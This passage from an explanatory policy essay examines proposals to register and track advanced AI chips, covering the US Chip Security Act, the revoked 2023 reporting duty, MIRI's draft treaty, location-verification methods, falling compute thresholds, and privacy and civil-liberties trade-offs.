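In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of each advanced AI chip sold abroad. The US government had earlier required owners of the largest chip clusters to report them, but it dropped that requirement in January 2025. Some researchers want much broader registers. One draft treaty would have international inspectors monitor most of the AI chips in its member countries.

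### Why regulators look at chips

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together, often for weeks, to adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. They also need data and software, but people can copy those onto a drive or send them abroad in minutes. Chips are physical goods, and few companies can make them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow supply chain for AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator could therefore count most new chips by monitoring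 a few factories. However, China is building its own supply chain, so the count would be incomplete without Chinese cooperation.

Large sites are also hard to hide. One H100, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a yardstick, draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs substations and transmission lines that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

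### The life of a registered chip

A chip register would begin at the factory, where the maker would report each chip's serial number. Someone could swap a printed number, so a stronger design would also put a secret key inside the chip for signing electronic messages. When the maker sells the chip, it would add the buyer's name to the register. When the buyer installs the chips, it would report which building they are in and how they are connected, because 1,000 linked chips can train a much larger model than 1,000 scattered ones.

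A registered chip needs a new entry each time it moves. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, governments would give at least 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for an international technical body to approve it. Broken chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction, since somebody might repair them. If, for illustration, 5 per cent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre failed each year, staff would have about 14 more broken chips to store and account for each day.

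Officials can first check the register by comparing its total with the number of chips made. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that factories have made a million H100s, and the register shows 930,000 installed, 40,000 on their way to buyers and 20,000 destroyed. The missing 10,000 are only 1 per cent of the total, but anyone who had collected them could reach the draft treaty's limit on training in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total.

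Inspectors can then compare the register with the machines. If 100 chips are missing from a hall of 10,000, checking 300 serial numbers at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. The visit must be unannounced, because an owner with a week's notice could borrow chips to fill the gaps.

A location check can test a registry entry without an inspector visiting the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip registered in Singapore answers a Singapore server within 4 milliseconds, it is at most about 400 kilometres away. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the exchange would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip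 can't pass for a near one unless somebody copies its key to a device near the server.

A location check does not reveal who is using the chip. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Every chip in such a data centre could pass a location check while a customer in China trained a model on it. Smuggling also makes any register less reliable, because a smuggled chip keeps its last lawful entry until someone checks.

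### Designs from 2023 and 2024

Early academic proposals would have recorded what chips were doing as well as where they were. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the whole training run, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and test whether the recorded training could have produced the snapshots.

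Shavit's scheme also needed someone to monitor the supply of chips. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so a developer with a secret stock could train a forbidden model on it and show inspectors only its other chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, discusses an international chip register. Makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so that governments would know how much compute each country and company had. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and suggests excluding small-scale computing from them.

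*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a system that relies more on the hardware. At first, those responsible for the chips would report the amount of AI computation to their own government and to an international agency. Later, the hardware would send its figures directly to the agency, and the member countries would agree on legal limits on computation. Owners could then no longer understate the figures on a form, but they might still tamper with the hardware that produced them.

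### The US reporting duty of 2023

The United States adopted a much simpler rule in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered machines in a single data centre that were connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second and were together capable of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI.

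The resulting list would have recorded sites and owners but not individual chips, so it would not have shown that 500 chips had left a building unless the owner reported it. Owners would have had to tell the government what they were building, but would not have needed permission to build it.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 but had not made them final when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked his predecessor's executive order, which ended the duty it had created.

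### The Chip Security Act

Congress is now working on a statute that instead aims to stop buyers abroad from passing American chips on to China. Eight House members from both parties introduced the first version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill followed a House committee investigation, which concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model.

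A replacement text from that July, U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), made the requirement more flexible by letting the department accept on-site audits, or certificates from an American company in control of the chips, instead of electronic location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to none (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*).

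#### What the June 2026 text would do

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's lead sponsor, offered a version of it as an amendment to the House defence bill in June. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the commerce secretary 210 days after enactment to compare tracking methods and report to Congress. Within a year, every covered chip exported, or moved to or within a foreign country, would need a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether the chip has illegally gone to a forbidden destination. Audits, certificates and timed location checks would all qualify, and the secretary could set different rules for different regions and companies.

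The provision closest to a register would let the secretary "maintain a record" of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each. The secretary could require anyone who designs, sells, guards or ships such chips abroad to supply the information. But keeping the record is optional (the secretary "may" do so), so the law could take effect without producing a register.

The rules would cover AI chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary central processors or network switches. They set no minimum number, so a foreign university that imported one covered chip would fall under them. They would not apply to an American company that kept its chips in the United States, even if it had 200,000.

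The bill became weaker in at least two ways between March and June. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the March version at length. That version required the department's final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location nobody could confirm, whereas under the June version the rule "may include" one. The March text also required tracking "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text ties it to what the secretary has recommended to Congress.

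#### Status in December 2026

By July, senators planned to add the Act to their version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Act was in that version by November, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

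On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Act to the final defence package. This was the last consent needed to include it, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century, and the president still had to sign it.

People familiar with the talks told Eastland that negotiators had made few changes, but the final text had not yet appeared. The June version is therefore a good guide to the law, but the two could differ, especially on points that depend on a single word, such as whether the record is optional.

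If the president signs the bill in December 2026 and the June deadlines are kept, exported chips will need a first tracking method by December 2027. The department would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger methods and could then take two more years to require them. Rehman therefore estimates a worst case of about four years.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, could lead to human extinction, and that nobody should build it until researchers know how to make it safe. Their treaty would halt its development, and the chip register is meant to show that members are complying.

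Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Some existing models exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check the developer's code against a list of permitted techniques. Smaller runs would need no approval.

To enforce these limits, members would have to house any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility. This is a data centre that the government has reported to the treaty's technical body and opened to monitoring. A large data centre could usually stay where it was, with cameras and inspectors added. A company with 200 chips would still own them, but might have to move them to someone else's data centre and use them over the internet.

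Governments would have 120 days to find and gather these chips and submit a register of them, which they would then update at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, as well as the connections between them. An appendix to the draft sets out a less optimistic schedule, in which sites with more than 10,000 H100s would be monitored on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100, but governments would have two years to track down the smallest covered clusters.

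Satellites and electricity records can reveal the largest sites but not a cluster of 16 chips in an office. To find clusters that small, Scher and colleagues would rely more on reports from owners, payments for chips that people hand in, sting operations and informants.

In addition to a register, the draft provides for controls on the transfer and use of chips. The technical body could refuse a transfer, although sales between members would normally go through. If it could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also allows for chips that the treaty's governing council could disable remotely. Initially, only the United States and China would sit on that council, each with a veto.

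Scher and colleagues would leave small stocks of existing chips off the register. They considered registering every chip and sale, but decided that few powerful chips would remain unaccounted for once governments had listed the larger stocks. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice someone buying single chips and combining them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They suggest that the United States and China could begin with modest steps, such as tracking chips within their own borders and making limited declarations to each other.

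### Who each threshold would cover

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common level of numerical detail in AI training. This makes it possible to compare the American reporting duty of 2023 with the draft treaty:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

101,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 6,300

The treaty's limit is therefore about 6,300 times lower. However, the executive order did not specify a numerical precision. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so if the order's threshold is measured in 8-bit operations, about 50,000 H100s would have triggered the American duty, and the treaty's limit would be only about 3,200 times lower.

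Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. At that price, the chips alone for a cluster of 101,000 would cost more than $3 billion. Few data centres, if any, had that many when the order came out, so the reporting duty was aimed at the few companies planning the largest sites, and a university or start-up would not have had to file a report.

The treaty would cover much smaller owners. Companies commonly buy H100s in servers of eight. A laboratory could keep two of these servers, which is exactly the limit, but if it added a third in the same building, it would have to move the chips to a declared facility or have its own site declared. University departments, start-ups, small cloud companies and some hospitals could own that many. Scher and colleagues also say that every supercomputer would be covered.

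The draft sets its limit partly to spare hobbyists, very few of whom own half a million dollars' worth of chips. But it also limits total memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Fifty-four gaming computers with 24-gigabyte graphics cards would exceed that, so on a literal reading a large gaming café might have to declare itself if its cards counted as AI chips. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex.

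| | US reporting duty (2023–2025) | Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | Draft treaty (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest holding covered | About 101,000 H100s at one site | One data-centre AI chip outside the United States | More than 16 H100-equivalents together |
| Rough cost of those chips | $3 billion | $31,000 for one H100 | $500,000 |
| Who would be covered | A few of the largest AI and cloud companies | Foreign buyers of any size | Laboratories, start-ups, cloud companies and supercomputer centres in member countries |
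| What officials would record | Site, owner and total computing power | Location and end-user of each chip, if the secretary keeps a record | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections |
| New power to refuse | None | None, though export licences already exist | Approval of transfers and of larger training runs |
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | In the final defence package, not yet passed | Proposal without government backing |

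The thresholds differ because they serve different purposes. The 2023 order also required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach that total in about 12 days, so officials could use a list of such clusters to see who could soon train a reportable model. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where the treaty's ban begins. The limit is set there because few people would wait that long to train a forbidden model.

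A fixed threshold would also become less effective as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, keeping the same control over abilities would mean lowering the limit from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then be registering ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They propose restricting research into more efficient training instead, which many scientists would probably find harder to accept than the register.

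### Objections to tracking

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible, according to Eastland. Nvidia's later actions weakened that argument. In November, Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Act, that tracking was technically doable. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign companies that rent out its chips to run a program called Fleet Intelligence. The program can report where the chips are, so that American officials can audit them.

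The announcement does not prove that tracking would work against a hostile owner. A cloud company that wants more chips from Nvidia has good reason to keep the software running. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips' security would withstand a determined government, and note that an owner could decline to install an update.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building location checks into chips would give attackers new ways into the systems that use them. This is a reasonable concern about any software that answers messages from outside. The June text reduces the risk by accepting audits and certificates, which add nothing to the chip, and by not directing the secretary to require hardware changes or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" cybersecurity. But if officials rely on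 audits alone, they cannot check a chip between visits.

Companies also fear that buyers will choose foreign chips without tracking. The June text allows the secretary to waive the rules if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. The secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and the figures behind the decision.

Rehman has the opposite complaint, that the Act is too slow and too lenient. It provides for "periodic" audits, which owners could predict and prepare for. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice. Nothing in the June text prevents the secretary from ordering surprise audits, so the department could fix this weakness in its rules without a new law.

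Chinese authorities object to the American government having any control over chips in China. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its security chief, David Reber, argued that chips should not have back doors or remote kill switches.

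The June text does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a certain area. A Chinese buyer might still doubt that an American company would refuse a later order from its government. The draft treaty would address this by giving China an equal vote over inspections and any shutdown. In return, Chinese officials would have to accept foreign inspectors, and there is no sign that they would.

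The civil liberties objection is that officials could use information about chips to watch or punish people who have done nothing dangerous. It applies most strongly to the draft treaty, whose inspectors could examine the code and data behind medium-sized training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the centralised chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They suggest keeping officials' powers narrow, sharing control among countries and publishing more about how the system works.

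They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unmatched power. This will persuade readers who think superintelligence is near. Readers who think it is decades away or impossible would see a sure loss of privacy in exchange for protection from an unlikely danger.

The Chip Security Act raises the issue in a milder form. Most of the users on its record would be companies, and the June text does not direct the secretary to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. It does not forbid this either, and Congress could extend the record to American owners later. The June text directs the secretary to prioritize confidentiality when designing stronger tracking methods but, as with printer tracking dots, no rule limits the record to its original purpose of export enforcement. Rehman wants the record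 to be compulsory partly because it could later help verify a treaty, which means supporters are proposing a secondary use before the register exists.

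## Which parts of the precedent apply to AI chips

Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument about what typewriter registration implies for AI chips. The closest is Pessimists Archive's *Remember Typewriter Licenses?*, a newsletter article on Romania's 1983 decree. It ends by suggesting that, in the debate over large language models, "it would be wise to consider this historical context." The article does not mention chips or explain what should follow from the comparison.

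Others have drawn on similar history to criticise controls on other technologies. Reason (2026), an American libertarian magazine, compared Soviet controls on copiers and typewriters with attempts to control 3D printers, and wrote that officials live "in fear of any technology that empowers individuals". TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, criticised the US government for blocking foreigners from two models from the AI company Anthropic, and compared this to banning the printing press. But the government could restrict those models without knowing where any chip was.

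The argument about chips is therefore a reconstruction. It has three premises:

1. AI chips are general-purpose machines, so most of the owners on a register would be using them lawfully.
2. A register gives the government leverage over the owners it lists.
3. Governments change, and a later one may want to punish its critics.

The conclusion is that a government will sooner or later use the register against its opponents.

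### Who owns the machines

People could type anything on a typewriter, and all kinds of people owned one. The same AI chips can likewise train a weather model, a translation system or a dangerous model. A serial number doesn't show which, so to find out, officials have to ask the owner or look at what the chips are doing.

Far fewer people own AI chips, however. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending chip registration, puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so a home computer that costs less does not contain one. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* argues that governments can regulate the largest data centres "without imposing onerous restrictions on small academic projects or burgeoning startups". That was true of the 2023 American reporting requirement, which applied from roughly 100,000 H100s, but it is much less true of the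 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would apply above 16 H100s.

The blog post defends *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together, and each makes sure it knows where the other's chips are. Chip factories, their customers and data centres register and submit to inspections. Plan A estimates that training one of the most capable models without AI chips would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

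Some readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted that a law could distinguish between the two kinds of chip. One called AI chips "omni-use" because they are optimised versions of hardware that billions of people own. Another predicted that manufacturers would design a chip just outside the legal definition, developers would switch to it, and officials would then write a far broader definition. Manufacturers do design around such limits. Nvidia, for example, made the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export rules. But the gap between a data-centre chip and a laptop is wide enough for now that officials could broaden the definition several times without covering ordinary computers.

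### What officials could do with a list of chips

Even a complete register of chips would not help police trace an unsigned text, which was the use of typewriter registration that most worried Romanian typists. A typed page carries marks from the machine that made it, but a language model's output normally does not identify a chip. If a dissident asks a model to draft a leaflet, any of thousands of identical chips could do the calculation and produce much the same words. The company that runs the model can hide a statistical pattern in the text, but this would point to the company's model or perhaps to a customer's account. To find the dissident, the police would need the company's records of who used the model.

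Refusal and confiscation do apply to AI chips, and officials might find them easier with chips than with typewriters. Ion Bugan could hide his typewriter by burying it in the garden. A company with 10,000 H100s has spent about $300 million on them, needs a large power supply and depends on a few manufacturers for replacements. An official can seriously damage the company by delaying a permit, without giving a political reason.

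This pressure could also cut off people who own no chips, even if a high threshold spares them the paperwork of registering. For example, an opposition newspaper might rent compute from a cloud company to search leaked documents. The newspaper wouldn't be on the register, but an official reviewing the cloud company's permit could suggest that the company drop the newspaper as a customer. The company would have little reason to resist, because it has thousands of customers and only one permit.

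A chip register would add less to a hostile government's knowledge than the typewriter register did. Most AI chips are in very large data centres, and sales records show where many of the rest went. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The estimate comes from the plan's proponents and assumes that the American and Chinese governments cooperate. Still, a government that controls or can compel the manufacturers could list most large owners without a register. There is no sign that Romania's militia had similar sales records for typewriters. A chip register would mainly add legal power over the owners, and that power varies greatly between proposals.

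### Whether a later government would misuse it

The communist registers are poor evidence of what happens to a register when the government changes, because their founders wanted political control from the start. Plan A's own forecast is more relevant. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades before 2040 at about 50 per cent. If that happened, each government could still have its lists and monitoring equipment, but no foreign inspectors.

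An authoritarian government could misuse a register without any change in how it governs. A treaty that included China would require Chinese officials to record who owned the country's AI chips. Foreign inspectors would check that the list was complete, but they would have little say over how the Chinese police used it. The Chinese government already makes internet users register, so it could surely list chip owners without a treaty. But a treaty would make the list more accurate and make foreign governments partly responsible for it.

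The premises support the claim that a register makes it easier for a government to target its opponents if it wants to, but not the claim that it "will" do so. British prosecutors rarely used the register of presses against radical printers, and there is no well-documented case of an American official using printer dots to trace a pamphlet. How much easier a register makes such abuse depends on what officials record and what they may do to an owner.

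Supporters of chip registers say they want to prevent large-scale harm, such as an AI system that nobody can control. That aim differs from stopping leaflets, but a stated aim is weak protection against misuse. Romania's reported ban on typewriter ownership by people who posed a "danger" also sounded like a safety rule. A better test is whether officials collect more information than their aim requires. To learn who could train a very large model, they need to know the site, the owner and the amount of compute, but not the names of everyone who rents time there. Similarly, the Romanian militia needed a type specimen only if it meant to trace texts.

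### Why thresholds may have to fall

The case for sparing individuals depends on the threshold staying high, but better training methods keep pushing it down. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and that the number halves every year. It takes 5,000 chips next year, 2,500 the year after and about 10 after ten years:

10,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 9.8

By then, a register that listed only owners of 10,000 chips would miss nearly everyone who could train the model. *The Closing Window* (2026) makes the same point about limits on training, arguing that officials have to lower the limit and that dangerous training also becomes possible on small, unmonitored clusters. It concludes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough for such training.

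Researchers can measure how fast the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by finding the first model that reached that level, then looking for later models that matched it with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this comparison to check its statistical estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three well-known figures. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) calculated an improvement of about threefold a year from the falling price of running models on standard tests.

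The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster fall, with the compute needed halving every two months. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10,000 chips today.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the estimate | Chips needed after 3 years | Years until 10 chips are enough |
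|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 1,250 | 10 |
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | 370 | 6.3 |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 156 | 5 |
| 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 46 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | MIRI | Less than 1 | 1.7 |

Halving every year is therefore at the slow end of the estimates. The figure of 60 is probably too high. A critic who commented on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post thought that it overstated progress, but that a threefold gain each year was too low. Estimates based only on a model's initial training leave out later improvements, including distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. But somebody has to train the larger model first, and that requires a cluster big enough to be on the register. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* agrees that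 the compute needed falls severalfold each year but warns against trusting the exact numbers.

Small owners may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers switched to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes helped more at larger scale. If later improvements follow the same pattern, someone with 10 chips will catch up more slowly than the table implies, though by how much is unclear.

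#### Cheaper chips

Falling prices would also make a fixed threshold cover more people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 per cent a year. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty sets as its limit cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate the same computing capacity would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten, so a limit meant for companies would start to cover enthusiasts. One Astral Codex Ten reader, who had built a home computer from cheap old server parts in 2016, worried about having to register the next one. Lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep exempting the same people, but better algorithms would give them a reason to lower it.

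Some people already suggest rules that would reach individuals. A commenter on *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* proposed limiting the memory of graphics cards for enthusiasts and adjusting the limit every year. Plan A would leave existing laptops and phones alone, but if production of consumer hardware were on course to about double, governments might cap sales through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s if there is no AI-driven boom.

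Readers disagreed about whether such a redesign is possible. Graphics and AI both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers, so one reader thought a chip could allow graphics and block AI only if the owner's activity were monitored. Others replied that manufacturers could make consumer chips slow at AI work. That would be less intrusive, but it would only increase the number of chips needed for AI, and better algorithms would reduce that number.

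#### Limiting research instead

Governments could try to slow algorithmic progress. *Additional research for Plan A* proposes heavily limiting it while deliberately letting compute grow, and Scher and colleagues also want to restrict algorithmic research. If the restrictions worked, the threshold could stay high and small owners would stay exempt. But a more efficient training method can fit in a ten-page paper, so officials would have to control what scientists write and share. The typewriter registers also served to control texts, and a chip register was attractive partly because it avoided that kind of control.

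The remaining choice is to abandon the register once it would have to cover too many people. A government that valued privacy might stop lowering the threshold, but it would have to explain why owners of 500 chips no longer needed to register even though their chips could do what 10,000 once did. Officials who had spent years warning about such models would probably find it easier to extend the register.

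### Monitoring what the chips do

If small clusters can train dangerous models, officials can learn little from a list of owners about which ones are doing so, and they have reason to monitor the computation itself. Plan A would go further and monitor inference, the everyday running of finished models. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of the plan, describes taps on optical cables that would let governments read what people send to AI systems and the replies.

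The plan offers some users "zero data retention", a promise that the AI company will not store their conversations. According to the critique, this promise would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with none. At those limits, one chip in a million would have the full promise. In the critique's words, the privacy rules are "a completely detachable part of the plan", because a government could drop them and keep the taps.

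An official with access to inference could read a leaflet while its author was still drafting it, without needing a specimen or a list of suspects. Content monitoring is the part of these proposals that would be most useful to a repressive government, and it would still be very useful if no individual had to register a chip.

One of the plan's authors answered the critique by arguing that surveillance would be worse without the deal, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about them. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of AI use were private. If he is right, the plan's supporters could give up much of the monitoring and still get most of what they want.

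Astral Codex Ten points out that AI companies already watch their customers. Before a person killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI had banned that person's account, and about a dozen employees had discussed whether to tell the police. The company decided not to. A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* thought direct government access would still be a substantial escalation. At present the American government has to ask the company for records and give a reason, even if the reason is false. With direct access, it would not need the company's help, and officials might be able to look without anyone outside the government learning of it.

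### Registers as a check on power

Communist states used their registers to watch people who had very little power, but a register of the largest data centres could help the public watch powerful companies and government agencies. Without one, a company or agency could assemble enough compute to build a far more capable system than anyone else had, and legislators might learn of it only when the system was in use.

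Plan A's supporters fear this outcome as much as losing control of AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that if nobody loses control of AI, the current race will by default give one company enormous power, which it may share with its government or lose to it. Under the plan, data centres that train AI would list basic facts in a public database, such as the size of each training run. Companies would also publish their research so that others could catch up. The authors forecast that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

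A public list would help even without the rest of the plan. If one company's share of a country's large-scale compute rose from 20 to 45 per cent in a year, rivals, journalists and legislators could ask what the compute was for. If the list were secret, only the government would know, and it could use the information to pressure the company or take it over.

The list would also have to cover the state's own chips. Older controls often exempted the state. Britain's, for example, exempted the king's printer. A chip register with a similar exemption for military and intelligence agencies would omit some of the most dangerous concentrations of compute. Governments would object that publishing the addresses helps foreign attackers. They could instead publish totals and show the addresses to a committee of the legislature.

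Governments can also hide chips that a register is meant to cover. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. That equals 150 clusters of 10,000 H100s, so registering enthusiasts would not address the largest gap, which is chips hidden by governments.

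Some critics doubt that any government would carry out the parts of such a plan that limit its own power. A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argued that the people carrying out any plan to spread power would always prefer a close variant that leaves the power with them. Astral Codex Ten partly agrees, conceding that a less idealistic government could ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but not require companies to publish their research. The register can therefore limit anyone's power only if it includes a publication requirement from the start.

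### Safeguards and their costs

The table lists several safeguards that lawmakers could write into a chip register. Each addresses a specific failure in the older controls but also makes enforcement harder.

| Safeguard | Historical failure it answers | Cost to enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose set by law | Romanian officers could refuse anyone they considered a "danger"; the Stasi wanted to use a print-permit rule against petitioners | Officials need a new law before they can use the list for anything else, such as verifying a treaty |
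| Fixed threshold | Poland's list ran from printing presses down to hand-operated screens | Small clusters stay off the list even after they become able to train dangerous models |
| Independent custody | The Romanian militia issued permits, kept the register and investigated leaflets | Searches take longer, and another organisation has to guard the data against spies |
| Appeal to a court | Romanian owners had little protection from an officer's opinion | An owner may finish a training run before the court decides |
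| Expiry date | Britain kept its register of presses for decades after the societies it was aimed at had gone | Owners can wait for the law to lapse, and foreign governments can't rely on it |
| No content inspection | East German councils read texts before anyone could duplicate them | Inspectors can't tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one of the same size |

An appeal offers little protection unless the body that hears it is independent of the one that made the decision. Pessimists Archive reports that Romanians whose permits the police withdrew could appeal once and had ten days to sell the typewriter to a state shop. Other accounts of the decree don't mention an appeal, and the article doesn't identify who heard it. If it went to the ministry that ran the police, it would have protected few people.

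For chips, a fast appeal matters as much as an independent one. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the 2023 order's reporting limit for models in about 12 days. If an appeal took a month, the owner could finish the run that officials wanted to stop. A judge could order the chips switched off in the meantime, but if each chip earned $2 an hour (an invented figure), a month's shutdown would cost an innocent company about $144 million. A special court that ruled within days would reduce both risks.

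*OHGOOD* outlines a dedicated organisation to keep the register of chip owners. If lawmakers made it independent, police would have to ask it about a particular data centre and could not browse the whole list. It would have to stay independent in an emergency, though, because that is when Poland's censors would have taken over the 1984 register.

An expiry date also offers limited protection, because a government can revive a lapsed rule. According to Pessimists Archive, Romania lifted its early typewriter controls in the early 1960s, and Ceaușescu later brought them back. The dates are uncertain, since the Bugans' experience suggests that some registration rule was in force before 1983. Lawmakers could require officials to delete the records when the law expires. Nobody could prove that no copy survived, but a leftover list of chips would go out of date faster than a list of typewriters,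 because data centres replace their chips every few years.

A fixed threshold and a ban on content inspection are hard to combine, because officials would know where the large clusters were but would have to rely on the owners' account of how they were used. One compromise is to inspect training but not inference. Inspectors would then see the code and data of a few companies, but not what millions of customers write. This would weaken enforcement, because Plan A relies on inference monitoring to stop a covert project from using commercial AI systems for its own research.

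These two safeguards would nevertheless be the most durable, because even a government that ignored its courts could not read conversations that nobody had recorded or look up small owners whom nobody had listed. It would first have to install taps and order owners to come forward, and by then they would know what kind of government it was. It could remove the other safeguards within a day by abolishing the appeal, seizing the register from its custodian and rewriting the permitted purpose.
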